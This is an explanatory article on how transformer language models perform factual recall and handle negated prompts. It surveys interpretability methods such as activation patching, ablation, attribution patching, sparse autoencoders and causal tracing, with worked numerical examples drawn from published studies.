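# Factual recall and negation inside transformer language models

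## What does a transformer compute when it completes a sentence about a fact?

Factual recall is when a language model produces a fact that it learned in training and that the prompt does not contain. For example, a model may complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy". If the prompt is negated to "The Colosseum is not in the country of", "Italy" becomes the only country that makes the sentence false. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, have studied prompts without negation closely since about 2022, but gave negated prompts much less attention until recently.

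The Colosseum sentence comes from *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), which puts "Fact:" in front of it because this slightly improved the models' performance. Below, the affirmative prompt is the version without "not", the negated prompt is the version with it, and the original answer is "Italy", the model's answer to the affirmative prompt. The model is always a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current assistants.

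### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer operates on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). A rare name such as "Colosseum" may take up several tokens. In basic training, the model's only task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. Beckmann and Queloz point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that we can infer little from this objective about how a model meets it, which is why researchers examine its internal computations.

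The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds of entries long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 12 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test animal, and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer holds a set of attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, so that after $L$ layers the vector at a given position is

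$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector of the token itself. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who set out much of the vocabulary that the field now uses, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and later components pick up what earlier ones have written there. What a component writes stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it by adding the opposite.

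The vector at each position can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In the Colosseum prompts, "Colosseum" comes before "in the country of", so the vectors at the name can't depend on which fact about the building is needed to complete the sentence. The name also comes before "not", so its vectors are identical in the two prompts at every layer, and whatever makes the model answer differently has to enter at "not" or at a later token. This is not guaranteed when the word order changes. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", an example from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), "not" comes before "Spain" and can alter the vectors there.

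The model predicts the next token at the final position, which is the last token of the prompt, here "of". Information about the Colosseum, countries or the negation can affect the answer only if it reaches this position by the last layer.

### From the final position to an answer

To turn the last vector into a prediction, the model takes its dot product with a stored vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, or raw score, and the softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write it as one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original token. A researcher can then calculate how much a particular head added to the logit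 for "Italy".

A raw logit means little on its own because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Most studies therefore report a logit difference, such as the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "Spain", which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". A difference of 3.56 makes the right answer about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

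The choice of the second token affects which components the measure detects. A component that raises the score of every country name by the same amount adds nothing to the difference between "Italy" and "Spain", yet without it the model might not name a country at all. Chughtai and colleagues criticize the study of Mary and John because its measure isolates how the model selects which name to give and leaves out how it comes to produce a name at all.

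Before each block and before the final comparison, the model rescales the vector by a factor that depends on the whole vector (layer normalisation). Researchers usually hold that factor fixed so that the terms of the sum still add up. The terms also depend on each other. For example, an MLP in layer 20 takes the output of earlier layers as input, so removing an early head changes many later terms as well as its own. The decomposition describes one run of the model and does not predict what happens when a part is missing. To find that out, researchers overwrite activations (patching) or delete them (ablation).

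### An attention head in two halves

Only attention heads move information between positions, so information about the Colosseum must pass through them to reach "of". The heads in a layer (12 in GPT-2 small) run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that a head's computation has two separable parts. One determines which positions the head takes information from, and the other determines what it takes and writes.

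Queries and keys determine which positions an attention head reads from. The head multiplies the vector at the current position $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query, and the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by another to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, measures how well the two match. Softmax then turns these scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$, which form the head's attention pattern. Because the weights must sum to one, a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to put its weight somewhere, and much of it goes to default positions. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, averaged the weights from the final position over all layers and heads of six models. Between 63.9% and 79.5% of the weight fell on the first and final tokens of the prompt.

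Values and the output matrix settle the "what". A matrix $W_V$ compresses the vector at each position into a short value vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and a matrix $W_O$ expands it again to the full width of the residual stream. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of these transformed vectors:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as the head receives it.

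For example, suppose a head at "of" gives a weight of 0.6 to "Colosseum", 0.3 to "country" and 0.1 to the first token. Suppose also that the transformed vectors from these positions would add 5, 2 and 0 to the logit of "Italy" if each had a weight of 1. The head then adds 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 to that logit. Reversing only the sign of $W_O$ would leave the attention pattern unchanged, but the head would then lower the logit by 3.6.

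### What the MLPs add

The MLP multiplies the vector at a position by a matrix $W_1$, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

with $b_1$ and $b_2$ as learned constants. The middle stage is wide, typically four times as wide as the residual stream, and its entries are called neurons. One common reading treats the block as a memory. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the input, and the more strongly it responds, the more of its own stored output vector it adds to the stream.

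Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised example of how heads and MLPs complete "Michael Jordan plays". A head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there combines the two names into one person, and that combination triggers it to add stored associations such as playing basketball or being a Chicago Bulls player. Another head carries these to the last position, where they make "basketball" more likely. The Colosseum prompt would work the same way, with the pieces of the building's name replacing "Michael" and "Jordan". Real models are messier, and attention heads can also store facts in their value and output matrices. But the example broadly matches the three steps described in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which early MLPs add information about the entity, the relation reaches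 the final position, and heads then extract the attribute.

### Facts and circuits

This literature treats a fact as a triple of entity, relation and attribute, such as Colosseum, located in country, Italy. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the terms subject, relation and object instead. The prompt supplies the entity and relation, and the model has to supply the attribute. Chughtai and colleagues define two sets of attributes to help classify what components do. One holds everything that is true of the entity under any relation, and the other holds everything that would fit the relation for some entity. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", the entity's set includes the NBA and the Lakers, the relation's set includes tennis and golf, and "basketball" belongs to both.

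A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a given behaviour. This definition treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, or smaller units inside them, and whose edges are the routes by which one node's output enters another. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary and John sentences has 26 attention heads, grouped by function, and covers 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. They searched only among attention heads and left the MLPs running as normal, so the circuit describes part of the computation for one family of sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this research, which looks for the components behind a capability across a whole dataset, from newer research that traces finer units through the model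 for a single prompt. Researchers use the word "circuit" for both kinds of result, but a circuit found for one prompt may not hold for another.

### Why "not" is a harder case

In the affirmative prompt, "Colosseum" and "country" each point towards "Italy" independently. The name raises the scores of "Rome", "Italy" and "gladiators", and the phrase "in the country of" raises the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and every other country. A model can add the two sets of scores, and "Italy" gets the highest total, which is roughly what Chughtai and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues observe that negation does not fit this scheme, because "not" can apply to any concept and so carries no information by itself about which answer is right.

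The effect of "not" has to depend on what it negates. Suppose instead that "not" added a fixed amount to each country's score, whatever the entity. Some country must gain the most, or tie for it; say it is France. This could work for the Colosseum, because the boost might lift France above Italy. But in "The Eiffel Tower is not in the country of", France already had the highest score without "not", and no other country gains more, so France still has the highest score and the model gives the wrong answer. The same problem arises whichever country gains the most, since every country has some landmark in it.

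Real models do better than this imaginary one, but they have a mild form of the same fault. Yoon and colleagues found that models tend to be biased towards one particular answer when a question contains a negation, and that they change their answer much less often when that was also their original answer.

The architecture allows a proper combination, but to handle negation a model needs attention weights that change with the words of the sentence, including "not", or the nonlinear step inside the MLPs, or both. Suppose a model had a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs, its attention weights were the same for every landmark, and "not" left the weight on the landmark unchanged. Layer normalisation aside, the logits would be a plain sum of contributions from the separate tokens. Inserting "not" would then shift a given country's score by the same amount for every landmark, and the argument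 would apply in full. In models with more layers, a head can take an earlier head's output as input, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. That output changes where the later head attends if it enters the query or key, and what the head moves if it enters the value. For example, information about "not" in the query at the final position could lower the weight that a head gives to "Colosseum".

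A further difficulty is that the negated prompt has many right answers, since every country except Italy completes it truthfully, while the affirmative prompt has only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that negative statements such as "Paris isn't the capital of Spain" tend to be less informative than affirmative ones. A model given the negated prompt must both avoid "Italy" and settle on another country. The models that Yoon and colleagues tested often failed to avoid the original answer, repeating it in 37% to 71% of the cases they had got right without negation.

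It also means that a logit difference for the negated prompt has no obvious second token. Zhou and colleagues fix one acceptable answer for each negated prompt in advance and compare its logit with that of the original answer. Yoon and colleagues compare the original answer with whatever the model produced instead. If the fixed alternative is "Spain", a model that correctly moves from "Italy" to "France" may still count as wrong if it scores "Italy" above "Spain". Using the model's own answer avoids this problem but requires the model to produce a suitable alternative, so Yoon and colleagues kept only the cases where it did for their study of the internal mechanism.

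## How do researchers find the components that matter?

Observational methods read activations from an ordinary run of the model, while causal methods change an activation and measure how the output responds. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches each kind of method to the claims it can support. Observation shows that a component's activity correlates with a behaviour. An intervention shows how a particular edit changes a measure, such as a token's average probability, over a set of prompts. Neither shows what the model would have done on a given prompt under an intervention that nobody ran.

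### Reading activations as words

The logit lens shows which tokens an internal vector would favour if it went straight to the output. The researcher applies the final layer normalisation to the vector, takes the result's dot product with every stored token vector $u_t$, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. For the residual stream at "of" after layer 20, the list shows what the model would predict without its remaining layers. For the output of a single head, it shows which tokens' scores that head directly raises or lowers.

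Direct logit attribution asks how much a component adds to the preference for one answer over another. If $x$ is the component's output on prompt $P$, its contribution to "Spain" over "Italy" is

$$C(x, P) = \text{LN}(x)\cdot(u_{\text{Spain}} - u_{\text{Italy}}),$$

where LN is the final normalisation with its scale held fixed. Zhou and colleagues compute this for the negated and the affirmative prompt and subtract. A head that contributes +0.5 with "not" and −1.5 without it gets a score of 2.0, and a head that contributes the same amount in both gets zero. The normalisation scale can differ between the two prompts, which would look like a change in the head. When Yoon and colleagues compare a component's output with and without negation, they therefore use the final scale from the affirmative run for both.

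Both methods measure only a component's direct effect on the output. Suppose an early head moves information about the Colosseum to the token "of", and an MLP ten layers later turns it into a higher score for "Italy". Both methods would attribute the higher score to the MLP, and the head's own output may look like noise. Researchers have to intervene in the model's computation to find such a head.

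### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching tests which activations carry the information that distinguishes two prompts. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes the method as three runs on two prompts. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in", which gives the baseline answer, "Rome". In the third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

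The standard practical guide is still Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, which shows how the choice of prompts affects what patching finds. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" traces how the model processes the landmark. Pairing the first prompt with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead traces the prompt's language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces the relation. Patching misses processing that the two prompts share. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the answer a country.

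To put a number on the effect, suppose the clean prompt is about the Colosseum and the corrupted prompt is about a landmark in Spain. The logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "Spain" is +3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference to +2. The share of the effect that the patch recovers is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%.$$

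The share can fall below zero or exceed 100%. The shares of different heads need not add up to 100%, because a later head may only pass on what an earlier one supplied.

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether an activation is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give different answers. Suppose a model outputs "Italy" only if heads A and B both supply information. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. If either head is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still supplies the information.

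An activation may also be sufficient only because it is a bottleneck through which earlier components affect the output. Patching the whole residual stream at "of" after the last layer always fully restores the clean output, since the patched vector already includes the effects of every earlier component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Denoising single components finds only the neuron, even though the neuron depends on the head.

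The measure can also mislead. In the example above, a patch that scrambled the model and left "Italy" and "Spain" with equal scores would move the difference from −1 to 0 and count as 25% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer the logit difference, but advise checking each answer's score separately. Probabilities are harder to interpret, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) had already found that the choice of measure and of corruption method can change the result. It recommended corrupting a prompt by replacing tokens, and gave tentative evidence that some other methods make the model behave abnormally.

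### Lining up a prompt with its negation

Patching requires knowing which position in one prompt corresponds to which in the other, and inserting "not" shifts every later token by one position. If "Colosseum" is one token, "of" is the seventh token of "The Colosseum is in the country of" but the eighth token of the negated prompt, where the seventh is "country". Patching by position number would overwrite the vector for "country" with the one for "of".

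Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by putting a filler word in the affirmative prompt, as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is". The positions then match, but "not" is being compared with "indeed", which adds emphasis. Yoon and colleagues insert the negation and skip it when they match positions, so they compare "of" with "of". This keeps the affirmative prompt natural, but it moves every token after the negation at least one place later, and that shift could cause some of the measured change. Some questions also need rewording before they can take a "not". "Who influenced…?" becomes "Who did influence…?" so that it differs from "Who did not influence…?" only in the negation.

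The choice of prompt pair also limits what patching can find. In the Colosseum prompts, the vectors at the landmark's name are identical with and without "not", so swapping them changes nothing, even if the name matters to the model's answer. To find where the model stores or looks up facts about the Colosseum, a researcher needs a different pair, such as prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre.

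For negation, Yoon and colleagues define the gap $g$ as the log-probability of the model's own answer to the negated prompt minus that of the original answer, counting all tokens of each. The share recovered is then

$$\frac{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{patched}}}{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{affirmative}}}.$$

This is the same calculation as before, and it again gives 75% with gaps of +1 on the negated prompt, −3 on the affirmative prompt and −2 after the patch. For their patching experiments, Zhou and colleagues instead average the logits of several right answers and several wrong ones, so a component scores highly only if it affects a concept such as "amphibian", not just the word "frog".

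### Removing a component's contribution

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component's output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which is usually less disruptive because zero may be an unusual value for that component. Resampling ablation, also called noising, replaces it with the output from another prompt.

These methods can give different results. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Italy" on every prompt in the dataset. Zero ablation removes the 2, while mean ablation keeps it, which makes the head look irrelevant. But zero ablation also removes everything else the head does, including work unrelated to the fact being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching between prompts in most situations. With any of these methods, a small effect may also mean that other heads have partly compensated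 for the change.

Attention knockout is a narrower method that stops a position from attending to certain others, to test whether information has to travel directly between them. The researcher sets the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the earlier example, the head at "of" gives a weight of 0.6 to "Colosseum", 0.3 to "country" and 0.1 to the first token, and adds 3.6 to the logit of "Italy". Knocking out "Colosseum" removes the 3.0 that came from the name, but the remaining weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they still sum to one. This raises the contribution from "country" from 0.6 to 1.5, so the head's total falls by only 2.1.

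Zhou and colleagues use a stricter version, attention sink ablation, in which a head may read only the first token and the current one. In the example, nearly all the weight would move to the first token, and the head would add almost nothing to "Italy". In code, this is the same as knocking out all the other tokens. Zhou and colleagues expect the model to stay close to its normal operation because these two positions already get most of the weight. The method also needs no second prompt, so it brings in no information from one. When a patch from the affirmative prompt turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the cause may be either the information the patch removed or the information it brought in. Zhou and colleagues apply attention sink ablation either to a window of neighbouring layers, to find where attention matters, or to every layer from a chosen one onwards, to switch off late attention.

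### Following information along a route

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component, so a large effect does not show which of them carries it. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component and holds the others fixed. This can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, head A affects the answer only through head B. In the second, A also affects the answer directly, and B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces such as the whole residual stream, then moving to single components, and using path patching last to test how they connect.

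Zhou and colleagues run the model on a negated prompt and, at the final position, replace the attention outputs of a few neighbouring layers with those from the affirmative prompt. They freeze the attention patterns in all other layers but let the MLPs recompute. They then count how often the model's preference switches from the right answer to the answer for the affirmative prompt. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the test cannot detect a component that works by changing where later layers attend.

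To trace how negation spreads through the prompt, Yoon and colleagues need a finer tool, one that isolates what one group of tokens sends to one position. They sort the tokens into groups. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", one group is the negation, another is "Spain", which identifies the original answer, and a third is "the capital of", which sets the category of the answer. The contribution of group $G$ to position $i$ in a given layer is

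$$c_{G\to i} = \sum_{h}\sum_{j\in G} a^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{O},$$

where $v^h_j$ is head $h$'s value vector at position $j$, and $a^h_{ij}$ and $W^h_O$ are its attention weight and output matrix, as before. They then remove this contribution from the layer's attention output $o_i$ and insert the one from the paired prompt:

$$\tilde{o}_i = o_i^{\text{current}} - c_{G\to i}^{\text{current}} + c_{G\to i'}^{\text{paired}},$$

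where $i'$ is the matching position. Everything that the heads bring from other tokens stays as it was. Unlike knockout, the swap does not make the remaining weights grow.

Suppose "not" lowers the weight that the head at "of" gives to "Colosseum" from 0.6 to 0.2, so that the name adds 1 to the logit of "Italy" instead of 3. Swapping in the name's contribution from the affirmative prompt brings it back to 3. The whole difference comes from the attention weight, because the value vector at "Colosseum" is the same in both prompts. In the question about Spain, the value vector may change too. The swap alone cannot show how much each change contributes, so Yoon and colleagues also run tests that change only the weights or only the values.

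Yoon and colleagues make each swap in four neighbouring layers at once, then move the window up by two layers and repeat. They do this in both directions between the prompts. The layers where each route has its largest effect suggest an order of events. But they caution that the results do not identify a single sequential circuit, because they test each route separately and the routes can interact later in the model.

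### Screening thousands of components

Patching needs a new run for every component and every prompt. The later layers of Gemma 3-12B, the main model that Yoon and colleagues study, contain 353,280 MLP neurons, so testing each one would be very expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the output score changes when an activation changes slightly. If a patch would change activation $a$ by $\delta$, and $M$ is the output score, then

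$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\;\approx\;\nabla_a M\cdot\delta.$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every component.

The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear. Suppose the score is $M(a)=a^2$ and a patch raises $a$ from 1 to 3. The score rises by 8, from 1 to 9, but the gradient at the start is 2, so the estimate is 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the patched component. Across three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost unrelated to it, so correcting only for the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. They instead add the next term of the Taylor series, which takes one more backward pass. The ratio of that term to the original estimate also indicates how unreliable the estimate may be. In the example,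 both are 4, so the ratio is 1 and the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with little computation and correcting only those with a high ratio. Splitting the correction into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

Yoon and colleagues rank neurons with the plain estimate, multiplying each neuron's change under negation by the gradient of the gap between the two answers and averaging over many prompts. They then test the top 256 neurons on prompts not used for the ranking. They reset these neurons to the values they take on the affirmative prompts, and compare the effect with that of resetting random sets of the same size from the same layers. They rank attention heads by how much negation changes each head's attention pattern. This second ranking is observational, so only the later intervention can show that the heads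 matter.

Automatic circuit discovery applies the same estimate to the connections between components, but often sums the scores over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show two ways this goes wrong. A connection that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero and drops out of the circuit. A connection with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John, preventing the cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while running the same method on different samples of the data changed only 3.9%.

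Negation makes it harder to score a head as a whole, since one head may attend to "not" from "country" and do something quite different at "of". Haklay and colleagues score each position separately and include connections between positions. To score these connections, they patch a single query, key or value vector, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change by the gradient. This can show whether a token affects where a head attends or what information it moves. On a task about completing years, their circuits matched the model about as well as circuits that ignored position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

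Haklay and colleagues combine prompts of different lengths by dividing each one into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. "Not" and "by no means" could share one label, but an affirmative prompt has no words for that span unless the researcher adds a filler such as "indeed".

### Looking for directions inside an activation

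A head or MLP can carry several kinds of information at once, and swapping its whole output mixes them. Distributed alignment search looks for a few directions in the activation that carry one particular kind. It patches only along those directions:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = h(x) + UU^{\top}\left[h(x')-h(x)\right],$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one and $x'$ is the other prompt. The rest of the vector stays the same. A training procedure adjusts $U$ until the swap produces a chosen change in the answer. Yoon and colleagues, for example, pair "What is the capital of Spain?" with the same question about France, and train $U$ so that the swap makes "Paris" more likely on the prompt about Spain. They train on affirmative questions only, and afterwards measure how "not" moves the activation along the directions they found.

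Training searches for directions that work, so success on the training pairs proves little. Yoon and colleagues therefore test new pairs and compare the results with those from same-sized random sets of directions. Even success on new pairs may not show that the model normally uses a direction. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the direction that seemed right had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction perpendicular to it.

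Sparse autoencoders split activations into reusable parts without a target answer. An autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild an activation $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $f_i$, called latents:

$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x) f_i,$$

with only a few of the weights $\alpha_i$ above zero for any one input. According to Zhou and colleagues, this can reduce the more than 10,000 neurons of a typical MLP to fewer than 100 active latents. They score each latent by direct logit attribution and read it with the logit lens. The yield was modest. They checked about 20 prompts, with about 50 latents for each, and found interpretable latents that promoted the right kind of answer for eight of them. In the other cases the latents made no sense, or the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild accounted for the effect. The set of latents also depends on the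 size of the autoencoder. Lin and Liu cite a comparison in which a smaller autoencoder lacked about a third of the latents in a larger one.

An attribution graph connects such latents for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible answers, and each edge estimates how much one node directly adds to another. A graph for the Colosseum prompt might link the name to "Italy" through a latent for Italian landmarks. Researchers usually hold the attention patterns fixed when they build the graph, so it shows what the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. This is a serious limitation for studying negation, because "not" may work by changing attention.

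### Testing components together

Heimersheim and Nanda separate exploring from confirming. To explore, a researcher patches one component at a time between prompts that differ in one detail. To confirm a proposed circuit, the researcher uses prompts that vary in every relevant way, corrupts everything outside the circuit at once, and checks that the model still shows the behaviour.

One-at-a-time results can also fail to combine. If patching head B lowers the logit difference by 1, it may lower it by a different amount once an earlier head A has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that ordinary patching generally can't tell, because patching A lets B recompute its output. They add two measurements, one with A replaced and B held at its normal output, and one with both replaced. Suppose the logit difference is 3 normally,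 2 with only B replaced, 1 with A replaced and B held, and 0.5 with both replaced. Replacing B costs 1 in the normal run but only 0.5 after the change to A. The discrepancy is

$$T = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0 = 0.5 - 1 - 2 + 3 = 0.5,$$

where $Y_0$ is the normal value and the subscripts name the replaced heads. If $T$ is zero, the effect of B carries over.

For two connected groups of heads in the Mary and John circuit, A and B, the typical discrepancy was 2.62% of B's usual effect, and the largest in the median run was 17.4%. Discrepancies were also small in a test on 24 new prompts. The experiment shows that the two groups' outputs combine almost additively, but because the researchers fixed B's output themselves, it doesn't show whether A changes what B would normally write.

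Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions behind such inferences. For patching, these include that the chosen components cover every causal route and that the patch does not activate a route the model does not normally use. They looked at a sample of 30 interpretability papers, mainly at the titles and abstracts, and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions.

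## How does the model gather what it knows about the entity?

In experiments on many models, the early and middle layers build up information about the entity at the last token of its name, even though the vectors at "Colosseum" can't depend on which fact the prompt later asks for. Researchers disagree about which components do this and how many layers it takes, and nobody has yet explained the computation neuron by neuron.

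### Adding noise to the name

Meng and colleagues found this position with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that blurs the entity's name instead of replacing it with another. Take their prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". In the clean run, the researcher saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the tokens in "Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token vectors. The model loses information about which building the prompt concerns, and "Seattle" becomes less likely. In the third run the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the saved vector at one token and one layer, and the model computes the rest as usual. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

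$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% with noise. Restoring a late vector at the final position brought the answer back, as expected. The new finding was a second site at the last token of the entity's name. Restoring one vector there, around layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed. The paper's appendix gives a smaller rise, to 15.0%, which recovers about a third of the loss.

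To find the components responsible, researchers restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the entity's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the prompt's final position.

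A further test supports a special role for the MLPs. The researchers restored the clean vector at the entity's last token but kept the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one from a higher layer still worked. So the MLPs in between must turn the clean name into something the answer depends on. Restoring the lowest layers did not lose its effect in this way when the researchers froze the attention outputs instead.

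From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a vector that identifies the entity and add remembered properties to it, and that attention later copies the result to the final position. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact, and tested this by rewriting the weights of a single layer. Researchers disagree about whether a successful edit shows where the model had stored the fact.

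Causal tracing does not reveal what the restored vector contains. Restoring it could help the model answer correctly because the vector already encodes "Seattle", or because it only identifies the Space Needle and later layers look up the city.

### Many attributes at once

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* examines the contents of that vector in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. The researchers first used attention knockout to find the layers in which the final position depends on the entity's name. They blocked attention from the final position to the name in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J. This lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60% when the blocked layers were in the middle and upper part of the model. Blocking attention to the tokens outside the name lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect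 in earlier layers. The model therefore has many layers in which to process the name before the final position depends on it.

The logit lens gives an idea of what these layers produce. At the last token of "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J produced "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". To measure such associations across many entities, the researchers collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each one, then calculated what share of the vector's 50 highest-scoring tokens were on that list. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the name's initial token vectors scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of these associations must come from the layers.

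The researchers then set either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the entity's last token to zero for ten layers in a row, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. They call the process enrichment. Early MLPs add many attributes to the representation at the entity's last token, and a later step selects the one needed to answer the prompt.

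The attributes rate measures association, which is weaker than factual knowledge. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is less accurate in early layers, so part of the rise in the rate could come from the lens itself. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens works better.

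### How do MLPs look up a fact?

Enrichment describes what goes into the MLPs and what comes out. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how the MLPs turn one into the other. They chose a narrow task in which Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, names the sport of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. Names suit the question because the model has to combine their parts to identify the person, as with Michael Jordan. The researchers kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, which may have let in some lucky guesses.

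The Google DeepMind team then replaced parts of the model with simpler ones. Attention head 20 in layer 16 carries much of the information about the sport from the name to the final position. The team used this head's weights and the output vectors for the three sports to build a fixed linear test that reads the sport from the vector at the name's last token. Using this test in place of all later computation at the name reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%. When the team applied the same test to earlier layers, it was right about 90% of the time by layer 6.

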